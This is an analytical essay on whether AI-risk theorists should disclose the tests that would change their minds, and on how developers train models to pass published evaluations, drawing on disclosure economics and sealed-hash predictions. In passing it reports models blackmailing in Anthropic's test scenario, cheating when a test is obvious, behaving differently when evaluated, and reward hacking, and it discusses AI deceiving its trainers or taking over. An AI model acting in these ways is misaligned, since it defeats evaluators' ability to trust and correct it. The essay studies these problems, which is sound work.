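Nearly all of this evidence concerns tests that many people already cared about. High scores on SWE-bench Verified and the Arena helped companies sell models, and journalists wrote about the blackmail test. There is no documented case of a developer training a model to satisfy a crux because one theorist had named it. In the nearest case, OpenAI used Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles in training o3, but those puzzles had a large prize and a lot of publicity, which few theorists' cruxes will have.

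Theorists often borrow a well-known measure for their crux, as the commenter with the 8-to-16-hour crux did. Keeping the crux secret can't stop developers from training for that measure, because they already have their own reasons to improve their scores on it. Secrecy is most useful when nobody else uses the theorist's test, but developers also have the least reason to train for such a test.

Developers would have more reason to train their models on a test if it became widely known. Anthropic published its full study of the blackmail scenario in June 2025, and about three months later it released Sonnet 4.5, which it had trained on similar dilemmas. If Yudkowsky named a warning sign in a bestselling book and journalists began asking companies about it, developers could respond in a similar way. But Anthropic had designed the blackmail test itself and had seen its own models fail it. A developer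 might ignore a sign that came from a critic it didn't respect.

A crux posted on a public forum can leak into the training data of every later model, even if no developer takes an interest in it. One post is unlikely to change how a model behaves, though. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues got a significant improvement from 14 million tokens of stories, which is about as much text as 10,000 posts of a thousand words each. A single post might still help a model recognize the test if someone later ran it.

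Targeting can also be hard to distinguish from coincidence. peralice's earlier post described models that kept cheating when the test was obvious. Fable 5.2 was found to behave differently only four days later, too soon for Anthropic to have trained a new model in response. If the gap were a year or two, such a response would be harder to rule out, and a theorist whose crux was met might suspect gaming when models had simply improved.

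Theorists could test directly whether publishing a test changes what developers or models do. They could write 40 tests, publish 20 chosen at random, keep the rest private, and compare how later models did on the two halves. General progress would raise scores on both, so a faster rise on the published half would be evidence that publication had an effect. If half of the published tests came from well-known theorists and half from unknown ones, the group could also measure how much the effect depends on how well known the theorist is.

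## What a refusal tells the listener, and what can be disclosed instead

Nobody has run that experiment, so a critic who hears "I can't say, because it would help developers" has to decide how to interpret the answer. Economists have studied a similar problem since about 1980, usually with a seller who knows how good a product is and a buyer who doesn't.

### When silence is bad news

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagines a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He may report or conceal each one, but he can't lie, because the buyer can check whatever he reports. The buyer can also tell when the salesman is concealing something. Milgrom proves that the salesman then reveals everything that matters to the sale, because the buyer assumes the worst about anything he conceals. Sanford Grossman published essentially the same argument that year.

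Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a course at Stanford, illustrates the steps with hypothetical students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only students with at least 3.8 tell employers their grades. The silent students then average 2.9, so anyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better to disclose. Once they do, the silent average falls to 2.45, which gives more students a reason to disclose. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until everyone has disclosed except perhaps the student with 2.0, who has nothing to gain.

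By this reasoning, a critic should take a refusal to name a crux as a sign that the theorist doesn't have one. But unravelling requires that speaking costs nothing, and Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) showed what happens when it does cost something. If T is the lowest grade that any student reveals and c is the cost of revealing it, then

T − c = average grade of the students below T

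because a student exactly at T must do equally well either way. With Smith's evenly spread grades, T works out at 2.0 + 2c. If speaking costs a student the equivalent of 0.3 grade points, everyone below 2.6 stays silent, and the silent students average 2.3. An employer who assumed that they all had 2.0 would be too harsh. If the cost is 1.0 or more, nobody speaks, and silence tells the employer nothing.

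A real information hazard is a cost of this kind if the theorist cares about the consequences. In the simple model every student faces the same cost, but a theorist's answer does more harm the better the theory is. Theorists with the best and worst theories may therefore both keep quiet, while those in between answer. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer with a similar result. In it, an outsider can harm a company and is more likely to do so after good news about the company, so the company may reveal only its middling results.

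Ronald Dye (1985) found that silence is also ambiguous because some people have nothing to reveal and can't prove it. If half the students had not yet received any grades, those with grades below about 2.83 would stay silent too, and employers would expect silent students to average about 2.83. Theorists with a real hazard likewise have an innocent reason for silence, and those with no crux can hide among them.

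A speaker may also not know what the audience would count as good news, a case that CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) considers. A theorist who names a modest test may please critics but look naive to colleagues, and naming a very demanding test may have the opposite effect.

Real listeners don't always draw the inference that the theory recommends. In the experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people with private information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many listeners were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Someone told that a crux is too hazardous to share rarely gets any feedback, because theorists seldom reveal the crux later. Sympathetic listeners are therefore probably too trusting, though a critic who already finds the theorist's view absurd may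 well be too suspicious.

### How much a plea of hazard is worth

Suppose critics ask 1,000 people for a crux. Of these, 100 have a crux that would be dangerous to reveal, 500 have one they could safely share, and 400 have none. An information hazard is the reason given for not answering by 90% of the first group, 5% of the second, and 30% of the third. These numbers are invented for illustration.

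The critics then hear 235 pleas of hazard: 90 (38%) from people with a dangerous crux, 120 (51%) from people with none, and 25 (11%) from people who could have answered safely. The plea nearly quadruples the chance of a dangerous crux, from 10% to 38%, but it also raises the chance that the person has no crux, from 40% to 51%. Both can rise because the plea makes a shareable crux much less likely. A critic would therefore be right that the person is probably bluffing, and a theorist would be right that the critic should take the possibility of a dangerous crux much more seriously than before asking.

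The table shows how the result depends on the inputs.

| Change to the example | Pleas from people with a dangerous crux | Pleas from people with no crux |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 38% | 51% |
| People with no crux plead hazard 10% of the time | 58% | 26% |
| People with no crux plead hazard 60% of the time | 25% | 68% |
| 2% of people have a dangerous crux and 48% have none | 10% | 77% |
| 20% of people have a dangerous crux and 30% have none | 61% | 31% |
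| People with a dangerous crux plead hazard 60% of the time | 29% | 59% |

What a listener can infer from a refusal depends mostly on how common dangerous cruxes are and on how readily people who have no crux claim that theirs is too dangerous to share. Nobody has measured either. Millidge would presumably estimate that dangerous cruxes are rare, and Byrnes that they are more common.

#### The reward for claiming a hazard

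In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), Millidge gives a reason to expect many unfounded claims that an idea is too dangerous to share. Such a claim implies that the person making it is clever and responsible, and nobody can refute it without seeing the idea. He compares this to a market in which it is "impossible to short an infohazard", so the price stays too high. He also warns that leaders can use such claims to protect their decisions from questions.

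Most of the people Millidge has in mind are sincere. In the example, the 500 people who could safely share their cruxes include those who wrongly believe theirs are dangerous. If 30% of the 500 made this mistake, instead of 5%, only a quarter of all pleas would come from people with a dangerous crux.

The reward for secrecy depends on the audience. Millidge was describing organizations and social circles where people already worry about AI and respect someone with a secret idea. A theorist who tells hostile critics that an idea is too dangerous to share is more likely to be ridiculed. The claim should therefore be more credible when making it hurts the theorist, as it does in a public debate that the theorist wants to win.

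If critics treat every claim of hazard as a bluff, they give researchers a reason to share dangerous information. *The true cost of fences* illustrates this with two characters, Aaron and Beth. Beth thinks her research is hazardous, but Aaron will take it into account only if it isn't. Because Beth believes the conversation might help prevent a catastrophe, she has a strong incentive to lower her estimate of the risk and share pieces that might plausibly be safe. Punishing claims of hazard more harshly would therefore reduce bluffing but also cause more real hazards to leak.

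#### What the refusal leaves standing

A critic who concludes that the theorist has no crux has learned something about the theorist but hardly anything about AI. Milgrom's salesman hides facts about the product, whereas a theorist who refuses to name a crux hides a fact about their own beliefs. If an engineer publishes calculations showing that a bridge will collapse and won't say what would change her mind, other engineers can still check the calculations.

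The refusal matters more to listeners who can't assess the arguments and so rely on the theorist's judgment. An estimate of an 80% chance of catastrophe is less informative if the theorist would give it whatever happened. These listeners have a good reason to give the estimate less weight, but no reason to replace it with a low one.

### Is the case for doom testable?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make the broader complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares have no test, rather than that they are hiding one. As evidence, they cite the pair's failure to foresee that language models would lead the field, or that models this capable would be so easy to make friendly, and the pair's later claim that their theory was compatible with both developments all along. The essay compares the pair's method to theology.

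Barnett and colleagues also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares discount good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's kindness is weak evidence about its goals, because companies trained it to sound kind and many different goals could lead it to do so. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would cast suspicion on a coworker who brings in homemade cookies, since a poisoner might do that too. They think such suspicion is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

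The cookies are weak evidence, because a poisoner would also bring them. People trust the coworker because they know from long experience that very few coworkers are poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems strong enough to take over. The two sides therefore start from very different probabilities, and the analogy can't show which is right.

S.K., a forum user who replied to the essay, argues that the theory predicts no plots yet, because no current model could survive without people or take over, so none would gain anything by trying. This is reasonable, but it means that good behavior isn't evidence for either side until models are strong enough to try. There may be little time left to act on the result by then, as Kokotajlo told Ruthenis about another test.

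S.K. also disputes that models' known misbehaviour is all recognizably human, citing a persona of OpenAI's GPT-4o that was obsessed with spirals and urged users to post about it on Reddit. This behaviour is stranger than blackmail or flattery, so it fits the "alien drives" theory better, but S.K. doesn't point to anyone who predicted it. The rival "human drives" theory is similarly hard to refute, because some human has done almost anything a critic could name.

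Other respondents deny that the case needs experimental support at this stage. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay argued that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems. If a person can work out how an AI might deceive its trainers, the commenter reasoned, we already have reason to worry that a clever enough AI could too. The commenter also complained that when researchers do produce such behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss the setting as artificial. This is a defence of using logical arguments, but their premises include claims about how training works, some of which researchers can test on today's models. Another commenter disputed one such claim in the essay, that training controls a network far more finely than evolution controls a brain. This commenter argued that developers choose a fairly simple measure of error and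 a standard rule for reducing it, and that both would easily fit into a genome.

#### Testable against whom?

Defenders of the case also argue that a prediction tests a theory only against a rival theory. People who forecast that general AI would arrive within decades and act as an agent, not just a tool, made a risky prediction relative to those who thought such AI was centuries away, but not relative to an optimist who expected the same AI and a good outcome. The optimist made no risky prediction relative to them either, so the charge of unfalsifiability applies equally to both. Ngo and Yudkowsky were in roughly this position in 2021, when they could not find a test that would distinguish their views.

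This is a good reply to someone who uses the charge to dismiss only one side, but it works less well for a theorist who is almost certain of doom. Anyone who puts the chance of doom at 99% claims to know a great deal about how minds and training work, and such knowledge should usually yield some surprising predictions about what happens before then. Yudkowsky has often answered this kind of point by saying that a chess spectator can be sure a grandmaster will beat a beginner without foreseeing a single move. But the spectator is confident because of thousands of earlier games between strong and weak players, and people have never competed against a superintelligence.

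A correct prediction deserves credit only if other people would not have made it. Another commenter on the forum made this point about reward hacking, which some people credit Yudkowsky or MIRI with foreseeing. A 1998 paper, published before MIRI existed, describes a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalized for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

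The charge of unfalsifiability fits Yudkowsky better than it fits the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. Yudkowsky recalled hardly any predictions of his own in 2021, while those participants named several observations that would reassure them.

### Disclosing part of the answer

A theorist can reveal something about a dangerous crux without revealing all of it, and this affects how a listener should interpret silence. A hazard explains why someone won't publish a mechanism, but not why they won't take a step that gives developers no information. If such a step takes almost no effort and the theorist still refuses, the listener can again draw the harsh inference Milgrom described.

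| What the theorist does | What stays hidden from developers | What others can check |
|---|---|---|
| Seals a prediction | Everything, until the theorist opens it | Its date and exact wording, after opening |
| Tells a trusted third party | Everything, unless that person leaks it | That a crux exists and looks dangerous, if they trust the third party |
| Has an outside body run a held-out test | The questions | The scores |
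| Names a family of tests and draws from it at random | Which tests will count | The family now, and the results later |
| Names the observation only | The theory behind it | Whether the observation occurs |
| States only how far they would update | The observation and the theory | Whether their later estimates match |
| Publishes after a delay | Everything, until then | Everything, but late |

#### Sealed predictions

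A sealed prediction uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. Anyone can calculate the string from the text, but there is no known practical way to recover the text from the string or to find two texts with the same string. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different string. The theorist proceeds as follows:

1. Write out the prediction in full, with a deadline and a rule for judging it.
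2. Add a salt, which is a long string of random characters.
3. Calculate the hash of the prediction and salt together, and publish it somewhere that records the date.
4. When the time comes, publish the prediction and the salt, so that anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that it matches.

Without the salt, a developer could guess the hidden statement by hashing "models will learn a new trade in a week" and thousands of similar sentences until one matched. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) gives the extreme case of a yes-or-no question, where an attacker needs only two attempts.

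Bricman's own proposal instead uses hashing to let developers test models for dangerous knowledge without revealing it to anyone who lacks it. Experts write questions about a subject such as bioterrorism and publish them with hashed answers. The auditor who assembles the test never sees the answers either, and keeps only the questions on which several experts' hashes match. Comparing hashes can't show that an answer is almost right, so each question needs one exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical.

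Developers have to hash their own answers in the same way, so the salt can't be secret. Bricman uses the question itself as the salt. The protection comes from a deliberately slow hash function, which takes one processor core about a minute per guess. At that speed, one core would need almost two years to try a million chemical names, but a thousand cores would need only 17 hours. An attacker could also use a language model to pick the most likely answers and try those first.

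A theorist should therefore not use this method to hide a missing ingredient of general AI. A developer with a list of 20 candidates could try them all in 20 minutes, and a match would confirm which one the theorist had in mind. A sealed prediction doesn't have this weakness, because the theorist keeps its salt secret until opening the prediction. Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the cryptographic algorithms in which their models found weaknesses, so a cautious theorist might also publish hashes from two unrelated functions in case one is weak.

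A theorist could cheat by sealing "AI will do this by 2028" and "AI will not do this by 2028" separately, then opening whichever turns out to be right. Someone who sealed all 32 possible sets of answers to five yes-or-no questions could later open a perfect forecast. To prevent this, the theorist can put every prediction in one document with one hash, or keep a numbered public list of seals and promise to open each on a fixed date. Readers should count any seal that stays closed as a failed prediction.

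Sealing a prediction works very well against test-gaming, because no developer can train for a test that nobody has read. Somebody still has to gather the evidence, so sealing is most useful when the prediction concerns something that others will measure anyway, such as METR's time horizons. It only postpones the problem of an information hazard, since opening the seal reveals whatever was dangerous. While the prediction is sealed, the critic also has nothing to argue with.

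#### A trusted third party

A theorist who explains the crux to only one person should choose a reviewer both sides trust, who can report whether the crux looks new and dangerous. Suppose the reviewer confirms 90% of the dangerous cruxes in the earlier example and wrongly confirms 20% of the other pleas. Then 74% of confirmed pleas would come from someone with a dangerous crux, compared with 38% of all pleas. METR played a similar role when it read the evidence that Anthropic later redacted.

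The theorist has to trust the reviewer to keep quiet. Conjecture acknowledges that, as its policy is currently implemented, trust between organizations that share secrets depends mostly on the threat of permanent damage to a leaker's reputation. That threat might deter a well-known researcher, but it would matter less to someone planning to leave the field or start an AI company.

Outsiders also have to trust the reviewer's competence. Millidge doubts that a small group of insiders could do this job, because requests would overwhelm it and because most important ideas come from people outside any such group, as when Einstein made his first great discoveries while working as a patent clerk. His objection applies more strongly to having insiders develop secret ideas than to asking one of them to check a single crux, which might take an afternoon. Even so, a reviewer can easily mistake an unfamiliar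 idea for a new one.

*Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* describes what can go wrong when only a few people hold the secrets. In the effective altruism movement, it says, staff at the funder Open Philanthropy effectively controlled who could learn about biological risks and had too little time to explain their reasoning. Junior researchers deferred to conclusions they could not examine. A review of a theorist's crux could lead to the same deference if the reviewer came from the theorist's own circle. Having two reviewers, one chosen by the critics, would reduce this danger but double the number of reviewers who could leak the secret.

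#### Private tests run by outsiders

When the worry is test-gaming, an outside body can keep the questions secret and publish the scores. In early 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, said it would keep the details of its methods confidential because revealing them would risk manipulation. It also said it would withhold results that were commercially confidential, sensitive or relevant to national security. The first reason is the gaming argument, and the national security restriction partly overlaps with the hazard argument. The institute has nevertheless released Inspect, its software for running tests, so outsiders can examine it without seeing the questions.

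The ARC-AGI contest uses two levels of secrecy. Entrants submit programs that run without internet access on a fully private set of 100 puzzles, so the puzzles never leave the organizers' control. Commercial models such as o3 run on their developers' servers, so the organizers test them on a separate "semi-private" set and accept that it may leak. Even the fully private set could still reveal information through its scores. By late 2024 the organizers had reported about 10,000 of these to entrants over several years, and they acknowledged that entrants could have learned something about the puzzles from them. They released a new version of the test in 2025.

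Keeping test questions secret helps only if whoever holds them is independent of the companies being tested. Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Only then did Epoch disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known this.

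Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing the arrangement sooner and that it should have negotiated harder. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and that Epoch was preparing a held-out set to check the results. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, because the released model was not the one from December and OpenAI had probably used more computing power. But outsiders could not rule out a breach, even though a private test is meant to let them trust a result without relying on the developer's word.

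Economists have found the same difficulty in other markets. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) surveys research on why sellers stay silent about quality and whether third-party certifiers report it accurately. A theorist who gives a crux to an outside tester should ask who pays the tester, who else can see the questions, and whether the contract lets the tester disclose both.

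#### Naming a family of tests

A theorist without an outside body can publish a broad family of tests and choose among them at random. Suppose the theorist publishes rules for generating 10,000 situations in which a model would benefit from lying, and announces that 50 of them will count. After developers have finished training, the theorist uses the numbers from a public lottery to pick the 50. Nobody can then accuse the theorist of choosing the cases that the model fails. A developer who trained on 500 of the situations would expect only two or three of them to come up.

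Developers can also use the rules to generate unlimited practice material. Training on generated dilemmas nearly eliminated misbehaviour on Anthropic's blackmail test without improving results on the broader audits, and testing on a random sample of similar dilemmas would not have revealed that the improvement was narrow. The family of tests therefore has to be wide enough that a model can do well across all of it only by having the property being tested. For honesty, it would need to cover medicine, money and office gossip as well as coding tasks.

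#### Naming the observation, or only the size of the update

A theorist who names the observation without the mechanism gives the critic most of what they asked for, and most theorists who answered did this. They would still need to be careful with any conditions attached to the observation. Company managers make a similar distinction. Smith cites Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2021), who found that managers on calls with investors sometimes refuse questions about amounts, places and dates, and attributed this to an unwillingness to reveal proprietary information.

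If even the observation seems too revealing, the theorist can state only its probability and its effect. For example, the theorist might say, "There is something I give a 20% chance of seeing within two years. It would cut my estimate of catastrophe from 80% to 40%." The critic can then work out that if the thing doesn't happen, the estimate must rise to 90%, since 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 90 = 80. Two years later, a theorist who has learned nothing else relevant should be at 40% or 90%, and should explain why if still at 80%.

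This reveals nothing a developer could use. It also shows that the theorist could change their mind, which is part of what the critic wanted to know. But the critic can't tell whether the observation has occurred, so a dishonest theorist could announce 90% anyway. Sealing a description of the observation at the same time would let the critic check the claim later, provided that the theorist could safely unseal it after two years.

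#### Publishing later

The harm from revealing an idea usually shrinks as developers find it for themselves. Zhu notes in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a presentation on Verrecchia's model, that people become willing to reveal more when the cost of disclosure falls over time. In the student example, reducing the cost from 0.3 to 0.1 grade points would lower the threshold for speaking from 2.6 to 2.2. A theorist could promise to publish a crux after three years, or as soon as someone else publishes the idea behind it.

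Zhu also mentions a less respectable motive for delay. A manager with bad news may be waiting for good news to offset it. A theorist could likewise wait to see how AI develops and then describe a crux that fits. Sealing the text at the start prevents this, but sealing doesn't help a critic who needs the answer before the delay ends, and a theorist who expects catastrophe within three years can't reasonably propose a four-year delay.
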